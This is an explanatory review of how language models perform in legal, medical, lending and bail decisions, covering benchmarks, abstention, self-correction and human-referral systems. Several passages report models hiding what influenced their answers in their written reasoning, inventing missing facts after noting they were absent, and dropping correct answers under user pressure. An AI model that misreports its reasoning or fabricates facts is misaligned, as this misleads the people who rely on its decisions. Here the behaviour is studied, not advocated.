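Judges can also ask a model what words mean without letting it decide the case. In 2024 Kevin Newsom, a federal appeals judge, wrote that he had asked ChatGPT whether installing an in-ground trampoline counted as "landscaping" under an insurance policy. He found the answer helpful, but the outcome of the case did not depend on it. Kieffaber (2025) compares this moment in law to when the computer Deep Blue beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov.

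A judge who consults a language model still chooses the model and the question. "Is a trampoline landscaping?" might get a different answer from "Would a homeowner expect a landscaper to install a trampoline?", and a judge who tried both could cite whichever answer suited the decision. This discretion is a problem for supporters of the method, who hope that a model trained on vast amounts of ordinary writing will give judges something more objective than personal intuition.

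*Generative Misinterpretation* (Grimmelmann, Sobel and Stein, 2026) makes the more basic objection that a model can produce text that reads like a judicial opinion without working from the legal sources to a conclusion in a principled way. People accept judicial opinions because judges are supposed to have done that work, and a persuasive text is no evidence that a model has done it. The paper also argues that no experiment can show whether a model interprets a text correctly, since there is no independent record of what legal texts mean.

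Arbel and Hoffman (2026), in *Generative Gap Filling*, found a way to create such a record for contracts. They took real contracts and hid a clause that the parties had negotiated, typically one about what should happen if a certain event occurred. They described the event and asked people and language models to predict what the parties had agreed. Members of the public were right about half the time, twice the rate expected from guessing. Law students did slightly better, experienced lawyers were right 59% of the time, and the models were right 88% of the time.

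The models' predictions depended partly on the wording of the particular contract. When Arbel and Hoffman rewrote a contract to favour the other side, the predictions changed accordingly, and when they withheld the contract, accuracy fell. They estimate that about two thirds of the models' success came from general expectations about how such deals work and one third from the contract's wording.

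Their results for unusual contracts bear most directly on whether learned models fail in unusual cases. The models were almost always right when the hidden clause was commercially normal, but only about 60% of the time when the parties had agreed on something idiosyncratic. Alkhatib and Bernstein would expect such a drop. Even so, the models did better on the idiosyncratic clauses than any of the human groups, so handing those cases to a lawyer would on average have made the predictions worse.

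This is a prediction task with a known answer, so it can't show whether a model would recognise that a clause ought not to apply. The results on hidden clauses also may not carry over to real gaps in contracts. Arbel and Hoffman argue that if a model can recover what the parties wrote, it can probably recover what they would have written about a matter they never discussed. But parties may leave a matter out because they could not have agreed on it. And if the disputes that reach court disproportionately involve unusual contracts, accuracy there could be closer to 60% than to 88%.

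### Jurors and reasonable doubt

A criminal jury must decide whether it has a reasonable doubt about the defendant's guilt. The law doesn't define reasonable doubt as a percentage, so jurors have to settle what counts as reasonable while they consider the evidence. In this respect they come closer than most judges to setting the criterion as they decide the case.

In October 2025 the University of North Carolina staged a mock trial with ChatGPT, Claude and Grok as the jury. UNC School of Law's *AI Jury Finds Teen Not Guilty in Mock Trial* (2025) reports that the three models discussed the case with one another and unanimously acquitted a Black teenager of robbery. The judge in the real juvenile case behind the trial had found him guilty. A single case can't show whether the models were properly cautious or missed something obvious in the courtroom.

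In *Michael Scott Is Not a Juror*, Harrington and Stillwell tested whether GPT-4, Claude and Gemini could predict how real jurors would respond to redacted confessions, from which the court has removed certain details. The models repeatedly failed, and their errors were systematic. This is a good reason not to use them as a cheap substitute for a practice jury. It is weaker evidence that they would make bad jurors, because real jurors may misuse a redacted confession, and a model that used it properly would then fail the test.

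### How courts and arbitrators use the models

*Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts* (Jaitley, Linna and colleagues, 2026) surveyed federal judges about their use of AI. Law360's *Majority Of Federal Judges Using AI For Work, Study Says* (2026) reports that 30% of the judges who use AI use it most often for legal research, and 15.5% for reviewing documents. Fewer than 5% use it to inform or make decisions. That figure may understate AI's influence on decisions, because a judge who relies on a model to find the relevant precedents also lets it affect the decision.

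Posner expects this kind of use to grow, often without public acknowledgement. Martin (2026), in *An AI Playground for the Courts*, argues that the AI tools available to judges are all unsatisfactory and proposes a secure, court-controlled system in which judges could test the latest models. Nielsen, Swoopes and Glassman, in *Law is vulnerable to AI influence; interface design can help*, worry that judges will rely on models uncritically and recommend better-designed interfaces to make this less likely.

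Private arbitration may use AI more extensively than the courts, and sooner, because the parties can agree in advance on who will settle their disputes. The American Arbitration Association has developed an AI platform for this purpose. Gandall, Kieffaber and McLaren (2025), who are selling a system called Arbitrus, claim in *We Built Judge.AI. And You Should Buy It* that it performs as well as human arbitrators and cuts the cost of a dispute from $100,000 to $10,000.

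Arbel and Hoffman suggest that contracts could include a "choice of model" clause, naming the model whose predictions a court may consider. This would stop each side from shopping for a favourable answer after a dispute had begun. But when one side writes the contract and the other only signs it, the side writing it could shop for a favourable model beforehand. For example, a company with thousands of customers could run its standard contract through every available model and name the one whose answers most often favoured the company.

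## Tests of language models on unfamiliar tasks and on their own reasoning

The experiments that compared language models with federal judges included no truly novel question, so they do not settle the two assumptions that Alkhatib and Bernstein made in 2019. They assumed that an algorithm's criteria change only after feedback or further training, and that it will keep labelling unusual cases with unwarranted confidence. Researchers have since tested both assumptions more directly, but they used games, medical questions and experiments on models' internal states rather than bail or hiring decisions.

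### Reasoning before the answer

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of one) at a time, calculating each from all the text before it. Older models usually began their answer at once. As *Medical reasoning in LLMs* explains, a reasoning model such as DeepSeek R1 first writes out a chain of thought. Some developers let users adjust how much the model writes. For example, *Performance of GPT-5 Frontier Models in Ophthalmology Question Answering* (2025) tested GPT-5 at four levels of "reasoning effort", from minimal to high.

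These steps can change the outcome because the model calculates what comes next from text that includes them. In the case of the student who never took a required earlier course but learned its material in a job, a model might begin by writing that the student doesn't meet the requirement. If it then writes that the requirement exists to ensure that students know the material, it may recommend a waiver. The change happens before the decision and without retraining. The moderation models that read a written policy can work in the same way.

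Unlike a teacher's waiver, the change does not carry over to later students. The model's parameters, the numbers fixed by training, stay the same, and the model has no record of the earlier case unless somebody stores its reasoning and supplies it again.

Another technique, test-time training, changes the model's parameters. Before answering, the system trains briefly on the few worked examples that come with the task. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes this as the breakthrough of the 2024 competition run by the ARC Prize Foundation, which tests how well AI adapts to new tasks. The technique helped one system score 53.5% on puzzles that each had their own rule. Test-time training does move the model's boundary for each case before the model decides it. But it needs examples with known answers, which a caseworker doesn't have when a family's situation is unprecedented.

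### Games without instructions

ARC Prize's newest test, ARC-AGI-3, consists of small computer games that the player has never seen. The player gets a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and, depending on the game, can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Without being told the rules or the aim, the player has to work out what each action does and what counts as winning, then plan how to win. Later levels require the player to combine what they learned in earlier ones. The designers left out words, numbers and familiar symbols, and they made the private games used for official scores deliberately different from the public examples.

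The score depends on both winning and how many moves a player needs. For each completed level, ARC Prize divides a typical successful person's number of moves by the model's and squares the result. A model that takes 100 moves where the person took 10 therefore gets (10/100)^2, or 1%, for that level. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, a model that completed the first three as efficiently as a person would score 40%, and one that used twice as many moves on each of them would score 10%. A model can therefore complete some of the easy levels and still score close to zero.

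When ARC-AGI-3 launched in March 2026, the best model was Claude Opus 4.6, which scored 0.50% in the April revision of the results. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.16% in July. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's Standard harness, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. A harness is the software that shows the game to the model and passes back its moves.

ARC Prize also reports that humans can solve 100% of the games, meaning that at least two of the ten people who tried each game finished it.

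Astra's other result, 99.9%, came in the same month from the Provider Adapter harness. With the Standard harness, a model has to write down anything it will need for its next move. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* explains that the Provider Adapter harness preserves the model's reasoning between moves and compresses long conversations so that the model can reuse earlier work. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had reported in July that GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six levels of one game when it could keep its reasoning. No leading model had got past the first level of that game with the official harness.

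The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* criticised reports, including its own, that compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, because Sol's figure came from the Standard harness. It also noted that Astra still scored 96.7% with the Provider Adapter when its reasoning effort was set to "none". For this model, keeping a record of earlier work seems to have mattered more than reasoning at length before each move. The 62.7% is fairer for comparing models from different companies, while the 99.9% better indicates what Astra can do with its developer's own tools.

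With the Provider Adapter, Astra needed fewer moves than the human baseline on 96% of levels. That baseline is the median among people who completed the level, so it excludes everyone who gave up. ARC Prize had wrongly expected models to need far more moves than people even when they won. Astra's run on the Standard harness cost about $26,000 for 55 games, or roughly $475 a game, compared with about $13 to pay a person to attempt one.

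### How novel the games were

A harness can also contain help from its designers. Researchers built one harness after studying a few public games. In early trials, it raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game, but the score stayed at 0% on another game. This is a reason to be cautious about high scores from third-party harnesses, such as the 99.95% that the Strands Agents developers report measuring for Claude Opus 5 with their own harness.

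Training on similar games could make the test easier too. ARC Prize believes this happened with its two earlier sets of puzzles. When it tested Google's Gemini 3, the model's reasoning used the puzzles' number code for colours, which the prompt had not mentioned. Solutions to the private games in ARC-AGI-3 are difficult to memorise, but the games would be less novel to a model that had practised on thousands of similar ones than to a person. ARC Prize has not reported evidence that Astra was trained this way.

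Despite these doubts, the results are strong evidence against the general claim that learned models can't adapt to a task nobody prepared them for. The best score on comparable terms rose from 0.50% to 62.7% in about six months, and the model inferred the rules of each game while playing it.

### Decisions that give no answer

In a game, the player gets feedback after every move. Pressing a key might show that it slides a block left, and if the player has guessed the rules wrong, the next few moves will probably reveal the mistake. Astra made good use of this feedback. In one maze game, where it could also write and run programs, it wrote one to check its predictions against what happened next.

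A bail judge usually gets one decision and, because of the selective labels problem, may never learn whether it was wrong. An employer who rejects an applicant won't learn either. A court also couldn't reasonably jail and release people to find out how the system works. ARC Prize points out that its games have fixed mechanics and goals and don't represent how open-ended the real world is.

Some of the skill might still transfer if a system could generate questions before making a decision. If a model detected an odd gap in a record, it could generate a question about it for the defendant or an officer, and this kind of exploration harms nobody. The judges in the mid-Atlantic city typically asked the defendant no questions, so there may be room for improvement. But no game tests whether a model would generate the right question about a person.

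Another difference is that a player of ARC-AGI-3 has to discover a goal that the designers have already set, whereas Facebook's moderators had to decide what the breastfeeding exception should cover. There was no hidden rule against which their decision could be checked.

### Medical questions whose familiar answer is wrong

Tests that use medical questions are closer to high-stakes decisions, because a model has to notice that the facts of a case rule out the usual answer. In *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) took multiple-choice questions from a standard medical test and replaced the correct option with "None of the other answers". A clinician confirmed that this was the right choice in 68 of the changed questions. Six models answered both versions in March and April 2025.

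| Model | Original questions | Altered questions |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 93% | 84% |
| o3-mini | 96% | 79% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 81% | 43% |

Scores fell least for the two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini. Scores for the three models not in the table fell by 26 to 37 percentage points.

A model that truly reasoned could still do worse on the altered version, although Bedi and colleagues argue that it would have done equally well on both. To answer the original question, a doctor only has to see which option is best, but to choose "None of the other answers" the doctor must be confident enough to reject all the rest. No doctors took the altered test, so some of the fall may reflect harder questions. But harder questions can't easily explain why Llama's score fell over four times as much as DeepSeek-R1's.

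Kim, Podlasek and colleagues (2025) did include doctors in *Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning*. They wrote 100 questions, called mARC-QA, in which a familiar clue suggests the wrong answer. In one, a patient is on a blood-thinning drug, which would normally raise concern about bleeding in the brain, but the patient has no brain. GPT-4o still answered that such bleeding was possible. In another, OpenAI's o1 suggested measuring blood pressure on the forehead with a special cuff that does not exist.

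Five physicians averaged 66% on these questions, while the best model, DeepSeek-R1, scored 52% and o1 scored 48%. Most of the models date from 2024, and no newer model's score on the questions appears to have been published. Kim and colleagues designed the questions to exploit models' tendencies and accept that doctors are unlikely to meet such cases, so the gap doesn't show how often a model would fail in a clinic.

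The familiar answer misled the physicians too. On the 20 questions that most of them got wrong, they averaged 36%, compared with 51% for DeepSeek-R1. Selecting questions that the physicians failed favours the model, but the result shows that the physicians and the model don't always make the same mistakes.

*MedEinst* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) is a larger test, and the models it covers include GPT-5. It uses 5,383 pairs of cases in which the patient's story stays mostly the same but the decisive symptoms change, so that a different disease becomes the right diagnosis. Its "bias trap rate" is how often a model that got the ordinary case right gives the same diagnosis for the altered one. If a model solves 80 ordinary cases and repeats its diagnosis in 40 of the altered versions, the rate is 50%. The study found high trap rates among leading models that did well on the ordinary cases.

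GPT-5 did not mention the decisive symptom in over 35% of its errors. When it did mention the symptom, it more often failed to analyse it properly than explained it away to fit the first diagnosis.

GPT-5 was also one of three models that checked the altered cases, and Chen and colleagues kept a case only if at least two of the three agreed that it pointed to the new diagnosis. So leading models could often interpret the evidence correctly when asked to check a particular diagnosis, but often missed it when making the diagnosis themselves. This suggests that some of the errors came from failing to look for contrary evidence rather than lacking medical knowledge. The cases were borderline rather than novel, because the researchers had chosen patients for whom two diseases were almost equally likely.

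A newer and much harsher test, reported in *Addressing benchmarking gaps in large language models for health and medicine* (Pan, Jian and colleagues, 2026), used an AI attacker that altered each question for up to five rounds, adapting to the model's replies. For the median model, 94% of the answers that were right at first became wrong. For o4-mini, the most resistant model, 69% did. These figures measure what an adaptive attacker can achieve over several attempts, not the chance that one unusual detail will cause an error. If each alteration independently had a 43% chance of success, five attempts would produce a 94% failure rate.

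All of these tests predate Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra. Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose quickly, so the newest models may well do better. But GPT-5 could write out its reasoning and still made these errors.

### Doubting, declining and correcting

Examining one's own reasoning involves at least four abilities: knowing when one may be wrong, declining to answer, correcting a mistake, and reporting what actually caused an answer. A system can have one of these without the others.

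Kim and colleagues tested whether models' apparent confidence matched their accuracy. They asked each question 15 times, changing only the patient's age by a few days, and measured confidence by how often the answers agreed. A model that chose the same option 14 times out of 15 would count as about 93% confident. Even the best models were more confident than their accuracy justified. DeepSeek-R1 was consistently wrong on 40% of the 20 questions that most physicians had missed, so a hospital that sent only the questions with inconsistent answers for review would not have caught those errors.

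A model may also have information about its own uncertainty that doesn't affect its answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) found that reasoning models internally distinguished solvable problems from unsolvable ones, but often failed to decline the unsolvable ones.

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) is the largest test of whether language models decline to answer questions that have no definite answer. It tested 20 models on over 35,000 such questions, including some that rest on a false premise or leave out a necessary fact. For example, a question might give a drug's dose per kilogram and ask how much to give a dog, without stating the dog's weight. A model passed if it expressed uncertainty, asked for the missing fact or otherwise avoided a definite answer. Another language model marked the responses, and its marks were right about 88%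 of the time on a sample that people checked.

The rate at which models appropriately declined to answer ranged from almost perfect on one set of questions with no known answer to almost zero on one set of medical questions. Larger models were hardly better than smaller ones. Training for reasoning reduced the rate of appropriate abstention by 24% on average. Some models wrote in their reasoning that information was missing and then invented it to reach an answer. Letting models reason for longer generally improved their accuracy on questions that had an answer but made them even less likely to decline those that did not.

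A likely cause is that developers train reasoning models on problems that have a correct answer, so the models get no reward for declining to answer. But the 24% figure comes from comparing only two reasoning models with the models they were built from. All the models date from 2024 or early 2025. Kirichenko and colleagues also found that a carefully written instruction made models decline more often, so an agency could reduce the problem without new training. However, they doubted that the instruction would improve how models reason about uncertainty.

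Early research on self-correction was discouraging. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang and colleagues (2023) asked models to review their own answers without outside feedback. GPT-4's accuracy on school mathematics problems fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one review, because it changed more right answers to wrong ones than the reverse. Reasoning models now review and revise as they write, so this result is mainly of historical interest.

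Pressure from a user can have a similar effect. *Performance of the Large Language Models on the Chinese National Nurse Licensure*, an evaluation of four AI systems from around the start of 2025, challenged their answers to 237 exam questions three times. Together the systems changed 149 right answers to wrong ones and 70 wrong answers to right ones. They would have done better to keep their first answers, unless correcting an error mattered more than twice as much as spoiling a right answer. The same calculation applies when a human reviewer overrides a model.

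Models correct themselves more successfully when they receive new information from their environment, as Astra did in its games. In decisions about bail or job applications, such information is seldom available before the decision takes effect.

### Whether the stated reasons are the real ones

An accurate account of how a model reached its answer would be very useful to a defendant who wanted to appeal, but a model's written chain of thought can leave out things that influenced the answer. Anthropic's 2025 paper *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* tested this by asking models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a note that a professor favoured a certain answer. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had probably influenced it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning in only 25% of such cases, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%.

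Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that included it, so a detailed justification can still omit what influenced the answer. Similarly, if a résumé's mention of a women's team influenced a hiring model, the model could write a page about the applicant's experience without mentioning the team.

Anthropic's *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2025) tested whether models can report on their internal states. Activations are the long lists of numbers that hold a model's intermediate results as it processes text. Lindsey recorded the pattern of activations that went with a concept, such as text in capital letters, then added that pattern while the model answered a question unrelated to the concept, which was whether it noticed an injected thought. In one trial, the model replied that it noticed something related to shouting.

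The concept appeared nowhere in the conversation, so the model could not have identified it by reading its own text. But Claude Opus 4.1, one of the best performers, detected and named the planted concept only about 20% of the time, even at the most effective strength. It gave no false alarms in 100 trials without a planted concept.

Another of Lindsey's experiments shows how a model's report about itself can be wrong. He inserted an out-of-place word into a model's reply and asked whether the model had meant to write it. The model usually answered that the word was an accident. When he also added the word's concept to the model's earlier activations, the model was more likely to accept the word as intended and sometimes gave a made-up reason for it.

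In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026), Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic looked for the part of a model's internal state that it can put into words, mainly studying Claude Sonnet 4.5. They calculated how small changes in the activations at some stage of the calculation, *h*, affect the activations from which the model picks its next token, *h*_final. They averaged this rate of change, ∂*h*_final/∂*h*, over a thousand varied texts and used the average to work out which pattern in *h* makes the model more likely to use any given word, immediately or later.

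When researchers asked a language model to think of a sport and name it, the activation pattern for "soccer" appeared just before the model wrote the word. When they replaced that pattern with the one for "rugby", the model answered "rugby". Its report therefore depended on its activations at the time.

The researchers then split the model's internal representation of each concept into these word patterns and the remainder. The word patterns accounted for only 6–7% of the representation's variance. Yet swapping them put the new concept among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with only 5% when the remainder was swapped. Most of what the model represents about a concept therefore contributes very little to what it can report.

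A model can also use information that isn't in a form it can report. When Gurnee and colleagues asked Sonnet 4.5 to continue a passage in the past tense, it did so correctly, but the word "past" appeared among the active patterns only when they asked when the events had happened. Similarly, asking a model whether an applicant's age affected its ranking might make it consider age without revealing whether age had affected the original ranking.

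The method finds only concepts that the model can express as a single token, so it may miss some that the model can report. According to Anthropic's summary of the research, when the researchers suppressed the reportable patterns, the model still conversed normally and recalled simple facts but lost its more complex reasoning. In another experiment, training a model to state ethical principles when interrupted improved its behaviour when nobody interrupted it. So the concepts a model is ready to put into words affect its behaviour, but they are not a complete record of the causes.

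### People who misreport their reasons

People can't reliably report their own reasoning either. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson (1977) describe asking shoppers to choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings laid out in a row. Shoppers chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. None gave position as a reason, and when asked directly, nearly all denied that it had made any difference.

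Nisbett and Wilson argued that people often explain their choices by working out what would plausibly cause such a choice, without observing what actually caused it. In the war-crimes experiment, there was a similar gap between the judges' decisions and their written reasons. Language models learn from millions of human explanations, so they may have learned to give plausible reasons in the same way.

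Neither a judge's opinion nor a model's chain of thought should therefore count as proof of what caused a decision. A model is easier to check, since researchers can add a hint or plant a concept and compare the model's account of its reasoning with what they did. They can't do this to a judge, although randomised experiments can reveal influences on judges as a group. But colleagues and higher courts can question a judge's reasoning over many years, and a judge has a reputation to lose.

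### What survives for language models and for risk scores

Language models can now change their approach to a case before the decision, not only after it, by trying one line of reasoning, finding a problem with it and switching to another. These tests don't show whether models are reflexive in the full sense, because none of them requires a model to decide whether a criterion still serves its purpose. Testing that would take cases like *Riggs v. Palmer* that were not in any model's training data.

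The criticism that models are overconfident has held up better. Models up to GPT-5 often missed the one fact that should have changed their answer, and the reasoning models that Kirichenko and colleagues tested were worse at declining to answer than the models they were built from. Both weaknesses could shrink as developers train models to express doubt. An agency that uses a language model now would still need to test it on the agency's own unusual cases, since a high score on ordinary questions is poor evidence of how the model will handle them.

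The 2019 claim still holds almost entirely for fixed risk scores. Virginia's tool adds 13 points for every offender under 30, and no step in the calculation can check whether youth should count against a particular person. The tool can't leave a case unscored or correct itself unless its designers write a rule for that. Most of the tools that courts use work this way, so progress in language models has not yet changed them.

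If the designers of a simple score publish its points, anyone can see exactly what produced a person's total, without having to trust an explanation as they would with a judge or a language model. Northpointe gave up this advantage by keeping the COMPAS formula secret.

Replacing the score with a reasoning model would not be enough to make bail decisions reflexive either. A model given only the ten facts behind the score in the Wisconsin trial could not discover that the defendant had missed court because of a hospital stay, however long it reasoned. It would need the rest of the file or permission to ask questions.

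## Sending unusual cases to a person

A bail model that has only ten facts about a defendant could refer the case to a judge who has the rest of the file. Alkhatib and Bernstein recommended deferring to a person when a model has low confidence. The system decides the ordinary cases, which leaves people more time for the cases that need it. This works only if the system refers the right cases and people decide them better than it would have.

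Some banks already work roughly this way. *The Human in the Loop in automated credit lending* (2025), from the German research institute HIIG, describes a "traffic light" that estimates the risk that an applicant won't repay. Green means approval, red means rejection, and yellow sends the application to a risk analyst, who reviews the applicant's finances and makes the final decision. The analyst can consider things the system overlooks, such as property that could secure the loan.

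One adviser told the researchers about parents on parental leave who applied for a mortgage he had never expected the bank to offer them. A caseworker told him to process the application manually. He doesn't mention a yellow light, so this exception may have depended on a conversation between colleagues. Front-desk staff normally aren't allowed to change a clear green or red result.

Most of these systems apply fixed if-then rules, not learned models. Some staff did not know what kind of system their bank used, which makes it harder for them to judge when to distrust it. HIIG relied on interviews and did not measure whether the analysts decided well.

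### The confidence rule

The simplest way to choose which cases to refer is to compare the expected loss from letting the model decide with the loss from a referral. Suppose a wrong decision has a loss of 1 and a referral has a loss of 0.2. If the model is 70% confident, letting it decide has an expected loss of 0.3, so a referral is better. If it is 90% confident, the expected loss is 0.1, so the model should decide. The two losses are equal at 80%, so the system should refer a case whenever the model's confidence is lower than that. Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, trace research on classifiers that can decline a case back to 1957.

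The 0.2 has to include the reviewer's mistakes as well as their time. If the time counts as 0.05 and reviewers get 15% of referred cases wrong, the total is 0.2. If they get 40% wrong, the total is 0.45 and the threshold falls to 0.55. A designer who counted only the reviewers' time would set the threshold at 0.95 and refer far too many cases.

The rule also assumes that the model's confidence matches its accuracy. If the model gives a novel case a confidence of 0.95, the system does not refer it, because the expected loss from deciding appears to be only 0.05. But if the model is right about only half of such cases, the real expected loss is 0.5, two and a half times the loss from a referral. Raising the threshold above 0.95 would send the case to a person, but the system would then also refer every ordinary case with a confidence between 0.8 and the new threshold.

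Language models have a similar problem, since they often repeat the same wrong answer. The hotline workers in Allegheny County were able to notice wrong scores because they saw every report. If they had been sent only low-confidence cases, they might never have seen a family that looked safe because its history had been erased.

### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

One fix is to test separately whether a case resembles the training data, and to send unfamiliar cases to a person even when the model is confident. Researchers call this test out-of-distribution detection. *Frustratingly Easy Feature Reconstruction for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) explains that a detector scores how likely each case is to come from the same distribution as the training data, and a threshold separates familiar cases from unfamiliar ones.

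Many detectors measure how far a new case's features, the numbers into which the model converts each case before deciding, are from those of the training cases. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) objects that this shows whether the features are atypical, not whether the case is of a new kind. For example, a lending model might learn to represent an applicant's income and debts but not the reason for a low income. An applicant on parental leave would then look like any other low earner, and the detector would not flag the case.

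A designer can build such a detector from ordinary training data alone, which is much of its appeal. But usually only a few features help spot unfamiliar cases, and the designer can't tell which ones without examples of such cases. The designer can use ordinary cases to set the rate of false alarms, but not to measure how many novel cases the detector misses.

False alarms can also overwhelm the reviewers. Suppose 20 of 10,000 cases are novel, and a detector catches 16 of them but also flags 5% of the ordinary cases. Reviewers then receive 515 cases, of which only about 3% are novel. After clearing dozens of harmless cases in a row, a reviewer may not look closely at a novel one.

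### Learning when the person is more accurate

The other repair, called learning to defer, accounts for how good the person is at each kind of case. Mou and colleagues give the standard rule, which is to refer a case if the person is at least as likely as the model to get it right. If the model has a 70% chance of being right and the person 60%, the model should decide the case, even though its confidence is below 0.8. If the chances are 90% for the model and 95% for the person, the system should refer it. This version of the rule doesn't account for the person's time, but a designer can add that.

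The system learns when to refer a case to a person by training on past cases that record both the correct answer and the person's decision. Mozannar and Sontag's 2020 method adds "refer" to the model's list of possible answers. Training always rewards the model for favouring the correct answer, and also rewards it for favouring "refer" if the person got that case right. The model therefore learns to refer the kinds of case that are difficult for it but that the person usually gets right.

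Such records are hard to collect. Because of the selective labels problem, many bail cases have no known correct answer to learn from. In content moderation, *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (Lykouris and Weng, 2024) points out that people review only the posts an algorithm sends them. That leaves no record of how they would have judged the rest. There is also no record of how accurate people are on kinds of cases that have never occurred, so the decision to refer a novel case must be based on how people did on familiar ones.

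*Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) tested a similar kind of guess by fitting a formula for combining human and model forecasts on some topics and applying it to a topic omitted from the fitting. The formula lost little or no accuracy on some of the omitted topics, but the relationship between human and model forecasts could change from one topic to another in ways that were hard to anticipate.

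A person's accuracy also changes during the day. Mou and colleagues cite a study in which 197 radiologists read mammograms in workshops. The radiologists correctly cleared about 83% of the cases without cancer early in the morning, but only about 72% late in the morning. A system that had learned only their average accuracy would refer too many cases to them late in the morning.

Mou and colleagues built a system that tracks how accurate a person's recent decisions were and refers fewer cases to them when their accuracy drops. It did better than the standard method on photographs, chest X-rays and hate speech, but the people in these tests were simulated. The system also needs someone to check the person's decisions fairly soon after they are made. A hospital might be able to do that for some scans, but a court may wait months to learn whether a released defendant returns.

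### Whether people do better on unfamiliar cases

A fall in a model's accuracy on unusual cases is a reason to refer them to a person only if the person's accuracy falls less. Liu, Lai and Tan (2021) tested this with online workers in *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations*. They trained simple linear models to predict whether defendants would break the terms of pretrial release or, in a second dataset, reoffend within two years. The training data included only defendants aged 25 or over in the first dataset and 26 or over in the second, so younger defendants served as the unusual cases.

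In a third task, the model had to identify a person's profession from a short online biography. Its training data left out the shortest biographies. The table shows the percentage of correct answers when people and models worked separately.

| Task | People, familiar cases | Model, familiar cases | People, unfamiliar cases | Model, unfamiliar cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breaking pretrial terms | 60.9 | 68.4 | 55.9 | 55.0 |
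| Reoffending | 60.0 | 65.5 | 54.5 | 56.1 |
| Profession | 63.5 | 84.1 | 68.4 | 76.6 |

The models were less accurate on unfamiliar cases, as expected, but people also did worse on the younger defendants. Referring all of these defendants to a person would have produced about nine more correct predictions per 1,000 in the first task and 16 fewer in the second. Neither people nor models did much better on young defendants than guessing, which would have been right half the time in both tasks.

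Each task had 1,296 participants, most of whom received some help from the model, such as its prediction or an explanation of how it worked. No group that received this help did significantly better than the model alone, even on unfamiliar cases. Liu and colleagues also let some participants change a defendant's details to see how the prediction changed. These participants found the help more useful but were no more accurate, and they were more likely to name characteristics such as age or race as important to their decisions.

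In the pretrial task, participants agreed less often with the model's wrong predictions on unfamiliar cases, which were those with young defendants. But their own mistakes cancelled out most of the benefit.

The participants were not judges, and they saw only a few facts about each defendant, so they had little chance of finding a "broken leg", a rare fact that should override the model's prediction. Young defendants were also new only to the model. The experiment is therefore a better test of distribution shift than of how an experienced official would handle a truly novel case.

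More recent evidence on language models is mixed. Physicians beat the best model on Kim and colleagues' misleading medical questions, but Arbel and Hoffman's models beat experienced lawyers even on idiosyncratic contract clauses. An agency can't assume that either result applies to its own cases, so it would have to test both its staff and its model on a sample of them.

### When people review every prediction

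If a system can't reliably pick out the cases it gets wrong, an agency might have a person review every case. An experiment on lie detection suggests that this can make a good model's results worse. In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments*, Loconte, Monaro and colleagues (2025) asked 373 members of the public to judge whether statements about events such as a car accident or an operation were true. About half were lies.

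Participants saw the verdict of a fictitious AI lie detector before giving their own. The researchers had set the detector to be right 89% of the time for one group and 54% for the other. Participants rated each statement on a scale from certainly a lie to certainly true.

With the accurate detector, participants' ratings had an AUC of 0.76, compared with 0.90 for the detector alone. AUC measures how well ratings separate lies from true statements, not the percentage of correct answers. With the poor detector, participants' ratings had an AUC of 0.57 and the detector had 0.54, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

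Participants departed furthest from the detector when it was very confident that a statement was a lie. The scale partly explains this, since an extreme rating leaves more room to disagree. But they did not depart further from confident verdicts of truth than from hesitant ones. Loconte and colleagues suggest that people usually assume others are honest and are reluctant to accuse them of lying. Participants who thought they were better than the detector also tended to depart from it more.

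None of the statements was chosen for being unusual, and participants knew nothing about the events beyond what they read. A fraud investigator who could call a garage might do much better. But the results support limiting reviews to cases where the reviewer has something to add. They also show that telling people how confident a model is won't necessarily stop them from overriding it when it is right.

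### Hiding the prediction or flagging it

Designers must also decide whether to show reviewers the predictions the model is unsure about. *Unequal Uncertainty* (Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) compares two options. With "selective abstention", the system hides an uncertain prediction and the reviewer decides without it. With "selective friction", the reviewer sees the prediction with a yellow flag warning that it is uncertain.

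Hiding the prediction prevents automation bias but discards information, because a prediction with a 65% chance of being right is still better than a guess. Friction keeps the information, but the reviewer may ignore the flag or use it as an excuse. Sargeant and colleagues worry most that when the model tentatively predicts an applicant will repay a loan, a prejudiced lender will use the uncertainty to justify refusing it.

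They conclude that friction is easier to defend under British discrimination law, but leave open whether it improves decisions. Their cases are hypothetical, and they present Angelova and colleagues' findings as evidence about lenders, although the study was of bail judges. The warning in the European hiring experiment seems to have had little effect, so a yellow flag may not have much effect either, though it might work better if it appears rarely.

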